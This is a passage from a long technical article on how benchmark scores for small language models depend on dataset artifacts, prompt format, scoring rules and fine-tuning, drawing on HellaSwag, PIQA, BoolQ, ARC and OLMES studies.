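| SmolLM2 1.7B | 69% | about 52% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | about 65% | 74% |

Without the passage, 18% of the items were answered correctly by all ten models, and 75% by at least one. Replacing the passage with meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") gave similar results.

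A model can use the passage and still choose the same ending without it, because the right ending can be the most plausible one both on its own and after the passage. Chizhov and colleagues therefore read too much into their figure when they conclude that the passage plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. Accuracy is more informative. Llama 3.2 1B got 19% of the items right only with the passage and 4% only without it, so the passage clearly helped. But its accuracy was 37 points above chance with the passage and still about 22 points above chance without it, so roughly 60% of its above-chance accuracy didn't depend on the passage.

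The same group released a software package, BenCheck, that runs this test on other benchmarks. With Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, it gave these accuracies:

| Benchmark | Chance | Full item | Question removed | Filler text instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| Global PIQA (English part) | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
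| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

WinoGrande is the only one of the four benchmarks where the score falls to chance. Its options are single words or names, so without the sentence a model has almost nothing to compare.

Accuracy on PIQA falls by less than 10 points when the goal is removed. In the outdoor-pillow item, for example, a reader who saw only the two solutions would still choose the trash bag over the tin can, because nobody can inflate a tin can. That is the physical common sense Bisk and colleagues wanted to test, so the result is less damaging to PIQA than to HellaSwag, where the clue is often just garbled English.

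Writing the items more carefully doesn't seem to solve the problem. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers wrote items in their own languages, following guidelines to make the two solutions as similar as possible and to avoid absurd wrong answers. Gemma's score on the English part still fell by only five points without the question, though that part has 100 items, so the drop amounts to five items.

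BoolQ is harder to answer from incomplete items. When Clark, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on such items, it scored 64.5% with the question alone and 66.7% with the paragraph alone, compared with 62.2% for always answering "yes". With both, BERT reached 76.9%, so most of its gain over the baseline came from combining the two.

### Errors in the items and the length of the endings

Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set. It found grammatical errors or typos in 30.9% of the passages, in 24.1% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the items. It also labeled 85.1% of the items as having a wrong ending that makes no sense even on its own. In one such ending, the advice is to change a car seat's color with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

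Errors in the wrong endings make items easier. Llama 3.2 1B scored 65% on the items where a wrong ending has a language error. Since it scored 62% overall, it must have scored only about 55% on the rest. Errors in the passage or the right ending make items harder, and the model scored 38% on the few items where the right ending is incoherent.

These counts are rough. Two people annotated 100 of the items and agreed only 40% of the time on whether an item has a nonsensical wrong ending. Gemini's labels matched one person's on 79% of the items and the other's on 47%, so the figure of 85.1% depends heavily on who is judging. Agreement on grammar was better, at 69% to 82% between Gemini and either person. Gemini marked the labelled answer as not the best one in 1.1% of items, and another ending as fitting equally well in 8.0%. But Gemini and the two people chose almost entirely different endings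 as acceptable alternatives, so nobody knows precisely how high a perfect reader would score. PIQA has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Bisk and colleagues checked the answers RoBERTa was marked wrong for and found that some were correct, although confirming them took a web search.

Ending length also affects which HellaSwag items a model gets right. With per-token scoring, Llama 3.2 1B was correct on 72% of the items whose right ending is the longest, and on 59% of the others. The right ending is the longest in about 23% of the items, so always choosing the longest would score slightly below chance, and a preference for long endings doesn't necessarily raise the total score. It helps on some items and hurts on others, and two models with different preferences can differ in score for that reason alone.

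Finally, the model may have memorized the source text. The correct endings in HellaSwag come from published how-to articles and video captions, and BoolQ's paragraphs come from Wikipedia. Web training data may include these sources even if it doesn't include the benchmark.

### Why a BoolQ score needs its majority baseline

BoolQ has a simpler shortcut than any of these. Always answering "yes" scores 62.2% on the validation set. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 65.4% zero-shot, about 15 points above random guessing but only about three above this baseline. Some smaller models do not clearly beat the baseline even with five solved examples in the prompt. In Gu and colleagues' tests, TinyLlama-1.1B scored 63.6% in that setting, Pythia-1B 56.8% and OLMo-1B 51.3%. The tests used a sample of 1,000 questions, which gives a margin of error of about three points, so TinyLlama's score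 is indistinguishable from the baseline.

A score below the baseline doesn't prove that a model learned nothing from the paragraph, either. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two kinds of question:

accuracy = 0.622 × (accuracy on "yes" questions) + 0.378 × (accuracy on "no" questions)

Three invented models show the difficulty:

| Behavior | Correct on "yes" questions | Correct on "no" questions | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
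|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 0% | 62.2% | 50% |
| Answers "yes" 91% of the time, at random | 91% | 9% | 60.0% | 50% |
| Draws on the paragraph a little | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 60% |

Only the third model uses the paragraph, yet its overall accuracy is lower than the first model's and equal to the second's. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two middle columns, distinguishes the models, but a reader can't calculate it from overall accuracy alone.

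Some small models give the same answer to nearly every prompt. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), seven models of similar size had to sort sentence pairs into three classes without examples, on the same 42,000 prompts. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 did the task reliably, while OLMo 3 and Granite managed only parts of it. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 chose the same label for almost every pair. Such a model could look competent on a test where that label was the most common correct answer.

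### Knowledge, the prompt and the wording

To get an item right legitimately, a model must have learned the fact, infer from the prompt what kind of answer should follow, and score the benchmark's wording of the right answer above that of each wrong one. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show which of these failed. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tried to separate them by training models that should have the same knowledge but express it differently.

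One study used a language model to translate 120 billion tokens of English web text into Spanish, then trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on each version. Each language had its own tokenizer, but both averaged nearly the same number of characters per token, so the English and Spanish models saw similar amounts of text. The training settings were identical. The study tested the Spanish models on Spanish translations of the benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured only knowledge, the scores should have matched across the two languages.

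On ARC-Easy, the 1-billion-parameter models compared like this:

| Way of scoring | English model | Spanish model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Per character | 66.6% | 60.7% | 5.9 |
| Per token | 65.7% | 57.7% | 8.0 |
| Mutual information | 61.2% | 56.9% | 4.4 |
| Model writes the answer itself | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |

No choice of normalization removed the gap, but it vanished when the models wrote their own answers. However, the written test also gave the models five solved examples in their own language, whereas benchmarks often put English words such as "Question:" in front of Spanish text. Janeiro and colleagues found that this mismatch makes the first words of an answer less probable, and that models failed zero-shot items they had answered correctly in writing. When the likelihood test used five examples and prompts in the model's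 own language, the gap shrank to 2.3 points, so more than half of the original gap seems to have come from the prompt.

To deal with the remaining 2.3 points, they developed ParaEval, a method that scores several wordings of each option. Another language model writes five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, including a very short one and a long one. A program deletes duplicates and any paraphrase that could belong to two options. The score of an option is then the log-likelihood of its most probable wording:

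score(option) = maximum of log P(wording | question) over all wordings of the option

With ParaEval, the English model scored 70.5% and the Spanish one 70.2%. On MMLU, the gap fell from 2.7 points to 0.5.

A second experiment avoided the difference in language. The researchers translated English text into Spanish and back, which changed its style but kept most of its content, and trained another 1-billion-parameter model on the result. On the original English benchmarks, this model scored 2.3 points below the ordinary English model on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points below on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, the ARC-Easy gap fell to 0.1 points, and the retranslated model scored 1.3 points higher on HellaSwag.

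Rewording only the right answers or only the wrong ones had even larger effects. At 1 billion parameters, replacing the right answers with their most probable paraphrases raised ARC-Easy accuracy by about 8 points, and replacing the wrong answers in the same way lowered it by about 12. For example, the models gave "Streak test" a higher probability than "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". The English model's score fell slightly under ParaEval, probably because the awkward wording of some wrong options had made the model less likely to choose them.

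These results call for caution because translation may lose some facts, leaving the models' knowledge only approximately equal. Raw log-likelihood also favors short answers, so part of the improvement may come from giving every option a short version, which makes their lengths more even. Models still score differently under ParaEval. On ARC-Easy, the English model with 8 billion parameters scores 83.2%, almost 13 points above the one with 1 billion.

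### Why developers keep using these tests

Despite their flaws, the scores rise as models improve. Under ordinary scoring with five examples, Janeiro and colleagues' English models scored 44.4%, 49.4% and 54.6% on HellaSwag at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Scores on tests that require written answers also rise, but from a very low level. Without examples, the English models gave an accepted answer 7.0%, 10.9% and 15.2% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The smallest Spanish model scored 4.8% on this test, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between training runs, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. On ARC-Easy, the standard deviation was 0.5 on a score of 70.0%.

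Gu and colleagues defend multiple-choice tests for small base models because a developer choosing between two training runs needs a score that distinguishes them. Even the part of a HellaSwag score that doesn't depend on the passage can help distinguish models. Accuracy without the passage was about 37% for Pythia 1B and 65% for OLMo 2 32B, so the stronger model was also better at picking out sensible text.

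Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag gives a useful engineering signal, especially in combination with other benchmarks. They object to using it alone to choose the best model and to treating it as a measure of common sense. Large differences in score are fairly safe to interpret as differences in general quality, but small ones are not. Changing the style of the training text produced a 4.4-point gap on HellaSwag between two otherwise similar models, which is much larger than LLaMA-13B's 0.3-point lead over GPT-3 on the same test.

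## How far can the evaluation setup move a score or reverse a ranking?

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and publish scores more than ten points apart. While preparing OLMES in 2024, Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for seven models. Their sources included the papers or documentation for Mistral 7B, Llama 2, OLMo and Llama 3, and Hugging Face's public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows three of the models, with the OLMES scores in the last row.

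| Source of the score | Solved examples | Formulation | Normalization | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | probably cloze | not stated | 43.2 | 48.8 | – |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | cloze | per character | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| OLMo paper | 0 | cloze | mutual information | 48.5 | – | – |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | cloze | per character | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
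| Llama 3 documentation | 25 | multiple-choice | none | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | better of the two | mutual information (cloze only) | 54.2 (cloze) | 67.3 (letters) | 79.3 (letters) |

For Llama 2 7B, the scores range from 43.2% to 54.2%, and the solved examples seem to account for most of the difference. With per-character scoring in the cloze formulation, the model got 45.9% without examples and 53.1% with 25. Its zero-shot score is 2.6 points higher with mutual information than with per-character scoring, though the two teams may also have worded their prompts differently. The formulation hardly matters for this model, which scored 53.1% in the cloze formulation and 53.7% by letter with 25 examples.

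For the other two models, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, the formulation matters most. They score 59.4% and 60.2% on the leaderboard but are 11 points apart in the Llama 3 documentation. Both sources used 25 examples, but the leaderboard scored the text of the answers (the cloze formulation) and Meta scored the letters. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave both models the same five examples. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored 56.2% and 57.1% with cloze scoring, and 67.3% and 79.3% by letter. Cloze scores on this test level off for strong models, which hides differences between them. Even Llama 3 70B reached only 69.0% with cloze scoring, compared with 93.7% by letter.

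Copying scores from different sources into one table can reverse a ranking. RedPajama-INCITE-7B, an older open model, scores 46.3% on the leaderboard, slightly more than the 45.9% for Llama 2 7B in the Llama 2 paper. But in every source that lists both models, Llama 2 7B leads by 5.7 to 8.9 points. Developers sometimes have to copy scores. Biderman and colleagues point out that Touvron and colleagues could not run some of LLaMA's rivals because the owners had never released them.

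These scores reflect practice up to 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. The evaluation setup also affects scores on benchmarks other than ARC-Challenge. Published OpenBookQA scores for Falcon-7B, another model of that period, range from 26.0%, about chance, when the model picks an answer letter to 53.0% in a cloze test.

### What OLMES fixed

Gu and colleagues wrote OLMES so that a phrase like "ARC-Challenge under OLMES" would refer to exactly one procedure. It sets the wording of each prompt and the solved examples, as well as the scoring rules and the choice between formulations. Each test has five examples, because adding more rarely changes the score much. Gu and colleagues picked them by hand from the training questions, skipping ambiguous ones. They also balanced the answers, because a model might learn to answer A if four of the five answers were A.

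For tests with more than 1,500 questions, OLMES uses a fixed random sample of 1,000. Gu and colleagues argue that prompt formatting affects scores more than sampling does, so running every question would waste computing time. OLMES also covers details that papers seldom mention, such as maximum prompt length and the model's numerical precision.

Even careful testers disagree about some of these details, such as how to average MMLU scores. OLMES gives each of the 57 subjects equal weight. Biderman and colleagues say that the correct method is to give each question equal weight, and that the choice can shift results by several points. In Gu and colleagues' tests of 15 models, the choice never shifted a score by more than 1.6 points.

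Gu and colleagues tested how much the remaining arbitrary choices matter by running five models on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and PIQA with three variants of the standard prompt. One variant had slightly different wording, one replaced three of the five examples, and one did both. Averaging the results from all four prompts moved no score more than 1.4 points from its value with the standard prompt, which they considered too little to justify four times the computing.

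Some individual scores shifted somewhat more than the averages. Pythia-1B's OpenBookQA score fell from 40.4% to 37.6% with one prompt variant. On ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 2B led Llama 2 7B by 0.3 points with the standard prompt but trailed it by 1.2 and 1.6 points with two of the variants. A fixed standard makes a lead that small reproducible, but the lead still depends on the prompt's wording.

### The space before the answer letter

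Some differences in setup are invisible to a reader. In tests that score the answer's letter, the prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and a space comes before the letter. The tester can score the space and letter together as one token, or end the prompt with the space and score the letter alone. The advantage of scoring the letter alone is that it matches the option list, where each letter starts a new line with no space before it. But the tokenizer would normally turn "Answer: B" into tokens that keep the space and letter together.

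*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports tests of 15 models with the answer letter tokenized either alone or together with the space before it. On MMLU without examples, all 15 scored higher when the space and letter formed one token. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gain was between 0.1 and 2.5 points, which was enough to reorder some of them. The base version of Gemma 3 4B trailed the instruction-trained version by 1.2 points with the letter alone but led it by 0.2 points with the space included. Among the large models, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct lost first place to Qwen 2.5 72B.

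Some gains on other tests were larger. Gemma 3 4B rose from 70.6% to 74.5% on ARC-Challenge, and Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points on HellaSwag. If one developer uses the bare letter and another includes the space, a gap of two or three points between their models may come entirely from that difference.

OLMES includes the space in the answer token and puts a space before each letter in the option list so that the tokens match. Matching them doesn't seem to help, since in the *Mind the Gap* tests Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.3% on MMLU with spaces in the list and 63.9% without them. Shuffling the options lowered its score by at most about a point, but listing them before the question lowered it by 16 points, to 48.0%.

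### Two setups that rank the same models in opposite orders

Qian and colleagues at the University of Oslo found that the evaluation setup can also determine which training data looks best. Their 26 small models had the same design and training settings and differed only in their training text, some of which came from the web and some of which was machine-translated from English.

In one example, they ranked six Norwegian models under two setups. Both used five solved examples, and both took each model's best score over several prompts for each task. They differed in five other respects:

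| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | cloze | multiple-choice |
| Measure | accuracy | answer probability |
| Normalization | none | per character |
| Rescaling of each task's score | chance becomes 0, a perfect score 1 | distance from the average, in standard deviations |
| Overall average | each category of task counts equally | each task counts equally |

The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under setup A and last under setup B. Two models trained on translated text moved from the bottom to the top. Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between two rankings, was −0.6:

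tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Six models form 15 pairs, so a tau of −0.6 means that 12 pairs changed order and three did not. A developer would have chosen different training data depending on the setup.

The example can't show which of the five differences caused the reversal. Accuracy, used in setup A, and the lettered format, used in setup B, both did badly in Qian and colleagues' wider comparison of small models. When a model hasn't learned to answer by letter, the probability it assigns to the right letter may mostly reflect how readily it produces any letter. Setup B may therefore have rewarded familiarity with the format more than knowledge.

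To find better setups, Qian and colleagues used 80 tasks and compared nearly 1,500 combinations of choices for multiple-choice tests alone. They defined their three criteria for a good setup as follows:

monotonicity = average rank correlation between a model's score and the amount of text it has trained on

non-randomness = (best final score − score from guessing) ÷ noise

ranking consistency = average Kendall's tau between the rankings at successive checkpoints

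The noise is the typical variation in a model's score over its last five checkpoints. Ranking consistency excludes the first half of training, when rankings are unstable under any setup. The table lists all eight choices and the options that did best overall.

| Choice | Options compared | Best for the models with 2 billion parameters | Best for three models with 7 to 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
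| Measure | accuracy, share among the options, answer probability | answer probability | answer probability, with accuracy much closer |
| Formulation | cloze, multiple-choice, hybrid | cloze | cloze overall, hybrid in Norwegian |
| Normalization | none, per character, mutual information | per character | per character |
| Solved examples | 0 or 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompts | one, average of several, best of several | several | several |
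| Overall average | by task or by category | little difference | by task, slightly |
| Rescaling | none or one of three methods | no clear winner | no clear winner |
| Choice of words in written answers | most probable word, or random sampling | sampling (Norwegian only) | not tested |

For small models, the researchers recommend using the cloze formulation, scoring answers by probability per character, and including five examples and several prompts. For larger models, they would keep the examples and prompts but consider using accuracy and the lettered format instead. The lettered format won 33% of its comparisons on ranking consistency at 2 billion parameters and 71% in the larger models.

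A setup chosen on small trial models may not suit the full-sized one. The correlation between the setups' ratings at the two sizes was 0.66 in Finnish but only 0.30 in Norwegian. Qian and colleagues also based their recommendations on comparisons of formulations in only Norwegian and Finnish, and ran no English tests.

### When the same setup is unfair

Testing every model the same way prevents errors from copying scores, but it can still favor one model. Biderman and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Falcon-7B on ARC-Challenge without examples. In the cloze formulation, Llama 2 7B led 43.5% to 40.2%. When the models had to answer by letter, it led 42.8% to 25.9%, because Falcon-7B couldn't use the letters and scored about as well as guessing.

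*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the letter and cloze formats on 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.1% by letter, which is about chance, and 62.7% in the cloze format. The base version of Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 25.2% by letter and 81.0% in the cloze format. A single solved example raised its letter score to 74.6%, so it could use the letters after being shown how. Llama 3.2 1B stayed at chance even with ten examples.

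The scores that Lee and colleagues publish for two small base models show how completely a format can decide a comparison:

| Test, zero-shot | Qwen3-0.6B, by letter | Llama 3.2 1B, by letter | Qwen3-0.6B, cloze | Llama 3.2 1B, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | **81.4** | 67.4 | 52.4 | **55.0** |
| ARC-Challenge | **62.8** | 44.3 | 33.7 | **35.5** |
| HellaSwag | **29.7** | 25.1 | 50.7 | **62.7** |
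| PIQA | **60.2** | 49.1 | 70.9 | **76.7** |
| Average of all eight tests | **56.6** | 46.6 | 45.0 | **50.1** |

Qwen3-0.6B beats Llama 3.2 1B on all eight tests when the models answer by letter, but loses on all eight in the cloze formulation. Either developer could therefore treat both models identically and publish an accurate table in which its own model wins every test.

The cloze scores on ARC are probably too low, because Lee and colleagues gave the models the bare question without the usual "Answer:", which left little indication that an answer should come next. With five solved examples, Qwen3-0.6B takes the lead on both parts of ARC in the cloze formulation too. On HellaSwag, where the cloze task is to continue a passage, Llama 3.2 1B keeps a 12-point lead.

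Adding solved examples can also change which format gives a model the higher score. On ARC-Easy, five examples raised the cloze score of Llama 3.2 1B from 55.0% to 68.8% but lowered its letter score from 67.4% to 46.0%. The usual advice to add examples therefore doesn't hold for every combination of model and format.

Lee and colleagues also trained a program to choose a format for each question, which raised Llama 3.2 1B to 88.4% on PIQA, almost 12 points above its cloze score of 76.7%. This gain is probably not real because, according to the paper, the program receives the position of the correct answer along with the question and the options. Suppose a model always answers "A" in the lettered format. The program can choose that format whenever the correct answer is A, which gets half of PIQA right, and use the cloze format for the other half. The expected accuracy is 50% + 76.7% ÷ 2, or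 about 88.3%. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 72.0%, and the paper reports 71.8%. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of the two formats, which doesn't depend on the program.

### Three possible remedies

Testers can adopt one fixed standard, average over several prompts, or let each model use its best format. Gu and colleagues' scores for two models on ten tests show how much the choice matters:

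| Score used | StableLM2-1.6B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 58.1 | 36.6 |
| Cloze only | 63.4 | 65.3 |
| Average of both formats | 60.7 | 50.9 |
| Better format on each test | 65.1 | 65.3 |

The case for a fixed standard is strongest when readers need to compare results from different teams, because it removes the differences in setup behind the ARC-Challenge table. But a standard that allowed only letter answers would put StableLM2-1.6B more than 21 points ahead, while one that allowed only cloze prompts would put it slightly behind. Teams using the same standard would get the same result, but they wouldn't know whether the format had determined it.

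Gu and colleagues reply that their settings are at least as fair as the many others in use, and that a standard shouldn't cater to a model that can handle only one type of answer label. This is reasonable for a finished assistant, whose users will expect it to handle ordinary questions in any sensible format. It is less convincing for a base model that a developer plans to train further, because the developer may care about what the model knows and can teach it the format later. Qian and colleagues also object that Gu and colleagues did not choose their settings based on how reliable a signal those settings give.

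Averaging over several prompts makes a score less dependent on one wording. Qian and colleagues found it worthwhile for both small and larger models, though Gu and colleagues saw little benefit when the prompts were already sensible. Averaging works for variations that affect all models in a similar way. If half the prompts use a format that one model can't follow, averaging reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In the table, OLMo-7B still averages almost ten points below StableLM2-1.6B because half of the scores in its average are at chance level.

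Letting each model use its better format removes most of that handicap, and the two models come out level. But taking the highest of several scores raises the result even when the model has learned nothing. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the best prompt beat the average prompt by 3.0 points of accuracy at the first checkpoint, when the models had barely begun to learn. The effect is smaller with only two formats, where a model that guessed at random in both on ARC-Challenge would gain about 0.7 points on average. The number of formats has to be small and the same for every model, or the developer who tries the most prompts will gain the most.

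Taking the better score from two fixed formats, as in OLMES, seems the best of these remedies for comparing base models, provided that the table also gives both scores. Readers can then see that StableLM2-1.6B and OLMo-7B have about equal best scores, but that only StableLM2-1.6B can reliably answer by letter.

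## How much does fine-tuning raise the scores, and what does it add?

A model that can't answer by letter can often learn to do so from examples, and most of these benchmarks come with thousands of training questions. To measure how much this training helps small models, Sood and Savelka fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, ARC-Challenge and SciQ, a set of crowd-sourced science questions with four options. They trained separate LoRA matrices for each combination of model and benchmark, using two passes through the training questions and the same learning rate each time.

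### Three ways to train on the same questions

Sood and Savelka compared three training methods, including label generation and gold-only training. In label generation, the prompt lists the options with letters, and training raises the probability of the right letter. In gold-only training, the input is the passage followed by the right ending, and training raises the probability of that ending's tokens. This method is close to how the model was originally trained, and it doesn't use the wrong endings.

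Their own method uses a classification head, which replaces the model's output layer. Normally the output layer turns the model's internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers in Qwen3-0.6B, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The head turns it into a single score. For a HellaSwag item, it works like this:

1. The program writes out the passage four times, each time with a different ending.
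2. The model reads each version, and the program takes the internal state *h* at the last token.
3. The head multiplies each number in *h* by a trained weight and adds up the results, which gives a score *z* for that ending.
4. Training adjusts the head and the LoRA matrices to reduce the following loss:

loss = −log [ exp(z of the right ending) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all four endings ]

If all four scores are equal, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. It falls when the right ending's score rises or a wrong ending's score drops, so the model also learns from the wrong endings. At test time, the model's answer is the ending with the highest score. Bisk and colleagues had trained 2019 models on PIQA in much the same way.

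For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the classification head scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher than label generation on every benchmark except ARC-Challenge, where the two scored the same. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, no difference between them was statistically significant. Gold-only training scored lower than both methods on every benchmark, often by more than ten points.

### Scores before and after

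The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest models. "Tuned" means fine-tuned with the classification head.

| Benchmark | Training questions | 0.6B, letter | 0.6B, log-likelihood | 0.6B, tuned | 8B, letter | 8B, log-likelihood | 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39,905 | 25.6 | 36.3 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 55.2 | 95.6 |
| WinoGrande | 40,398 | 49.6 | 56.0 | 70.8 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 89.5 |
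| PIQA | 16,113 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.8 | 86.5 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| SciQ | 11,679 | 49.2 | 67.6 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 90.3 | 96.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 27.6 | 31.7 | 63.6 | 90.0 | 55.1 | 91.1 |

Fine-tuning added an average of 25 points for the smallest model and 9 for the largest, compared with the better of the two zero-shot scores on each benchmark. Much of the difference is because the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, could already answer by letter, and it gained one point on ARC-Challenge.

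Fine-tuning can narrow or widen the gap between small and large models. On HellaSwag, the larger model's lead is 55 points by letter, 19 by log-likelihood and 15 after fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, the lead grows from 11 points by letter and 9 by log-likelihood to 19 after fine-tuning. Neither zero-shot protocol had brought out much of what the larger model could do on WinoGrande.

Sood and Savelka don't state whether they used the base version of the Qwen3 models or the version trained further as an assistant. They turned off the models' "thinking mode" and used the chat format for the lettered prompts, which suggests they used the assistant version. Their zero-shot scores therefore probably don't belong in a table with other published scores for base models.

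The zero-shot log-likelihood scores also appear to be raw, with no adjustment for length. Sood and Savelka computed log-likelihood scores for their fine-tuned models too, under several rules. After fine-tuning with label generation on HellaSwag, Qwen3-0.6B scored 36.4% under the raw rule, almost the same as its zero-shot 36.3%, and 47.9% under the per-character rule. Its zero-shot score under the per-character rule would therefore probably have been about 48% too, which would reduce the gain from fine-tuning from 45 points to about 33. By the same reasoning, the larger model's zero-shot lead would be about 27 points instead of 19.

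Under the raw rule, gold-only training raised Qwen3-0.6B's HellaSwag score by less than five points, to 40.9%. The main results table gives 53.0% after this training, but that is a per-character score. Comparing it with the raw zero-shot score would be a similar mistake, and would make the gain look like 17 points.

### Learning the answer format

Fine-tuning can teach a model how to give its answer, what each label means, what right and wrong answers in one dataset tend to look like, or facts it didn't know. A single accuracy figure combines all four, but the size of the training set gives some indication of which mattered.

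ARC-Challenge has only 1,119 training questions, so two passes at 64 questions per update come to about 35 updates of the weights. Label generation still raised Qwen3-0.6B from 27.6% to 64.0%. The model can hardly have learned much science from so little training, and most of the test questions ask about other things anyway. Science learning is even less likely to explain the gain because Lee and colleagues' base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 62.8% by letter on the same benchmark with no training. The two teams used different prompts and probably different versions of the model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that nearly all of the 36-point gain came from learning to connect options with letters in one particular prompt.

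The lettered test compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, so the untrained model couldn't lose points by starting a sentence instead of giving a letter. It still chose letters almost at random. On the two science tests, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model led the fine-tuned 0.6-billion one by 5 points on SciQ and 27 on ARC-Challenge. Sood and Savelka attribute the small model's lower ceiling on ARC-Challenge partly to missing facts, which a different training method can't supply.

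### Learning the labels, and a case where tuning hurt

EleutherAI found that fine-tuning greatly raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. It trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, its own open model with 2.7 billion parameters, for 1,100 steps on all the tasks in its evaluation harness that had training questions. It combined these datasets, more than thirty in total, because training a separate model for each would have taken too long. The experimenter expected the tuned model to do better on every task, but found the two models about even overall.

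| Task | What the model has to do | Trained on? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Say whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | yes | 33.9 | 72.9 |
| QQP | Say whether two questions mean the same | yes | 36.8 | 84.3 |
| HellaSwag, adjusted for length | Continue a passage | yes | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| PIQA, adjusted for length | Continue a practical goal with a solution | yes | 72.9 | 70.8 |
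| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a paragraph | yes | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | no | 62.2 | 38.7 |
| PubMedQA | Answer a question about a medical abstract | no | 56.5 | 49.6 |

GPT-Neo started at chance on MNLI, which is about one in three because the task has three labels. A model trained on ordinary text learns little about which label to put after a pair of sentences, even if it represents how the sentences are related. Fine-tuning examples teach it which label goes with which relation. MNLI also has a large training set, so the model may have become better at judging the sentences as well as learning the labels, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

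HellaSwag and PIQA have no such labels in the cloze formulation, and GPT-Neo already did fairly well on both. The joint training seems to have damaged the model's general text prediction, since its perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 5.6 to 27.8. That damage would probably hurt performance on any benchmark that relies on the probabilities of ordinary sentences.

The losses could also be due to too little training or poor settings. Many datasets shared 1,100 steps, so some may have received very little training, and EleutherAI doesn't report the learning rate or how often each dataset appeared. Training can raise cloze scores, since gold-only training on HellaSwag alone improved the score of every Qwen3 model with a zero-shot figure.

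BoolQ is an exception, because its score fell even though it has labels. With one solved example in the prompt, the tuned model did improve, from 53.6% to 62.0%, but that is only about the majority baseline. GPT-Neo may have learned only that "yes" is the more common answer in the training data.

### Learning the dataset

The gain on HellaSwag is too large for the answer format to explain. The fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B reached 78.5% when answering by letter and 81.0% with the classification head. The best zero-shot score cited so far for a model of that name is 50.7%, from Lee and colleagues' cloze test of the base version. About 30 points must come from what the model learned from HellaSwag's 39,905 training items.

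Fine-tuning may add skill at recognizing machine-written text, which BERT had learned from SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor. The same language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag's training and test sets. The weak result of gold-only training fits this explanation. Qwen3-0.6B reached only 53.0% when trained on the same passages and right endings without the wrong endings.

The same result also fits a more favorable explanation, that a model learns to judge endings better when it sees good and bad ones side by side. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on the endings without the passages would help to decide between the two explanations. Sood and Savelka didn't run that test, so we can't tell from their 81.0% how much of the new skill depends on the passage.

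On HellaSwag, Qwen3-0.6B's gains from fine-tuning appeared only when it answered in the way it had been trained to. Label generation raised its letter score by 53 points, but its raw log-likelihood score, which uses the model's ordinary text probabilities, only went from 36.3% to 36.4%. Training with the classification head also left the raw score at 36.4%. On WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, training with the head did raise raw log-likelihood scores, by 5 to 13 points for the three models with a published zero-shot figure.

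The best evidence that fine-tuning adds knowledge comes from SciQ. Gold-only training, which doesn't teach the model answer letters or show it wrong options, raised Qwen3-0.6B's raw score from 67.6% to 85.1% after training on 11,679 SciQ questions. Some of the facts in those questions could well recur in the test. But the model may also have learned that SciQ answers are short technical terms, which would make the right kind of answer more probable on every question. Testing the tuned model on the same facts in a different format would help distinguish these explanations.

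### A misleading before-and-after comparison

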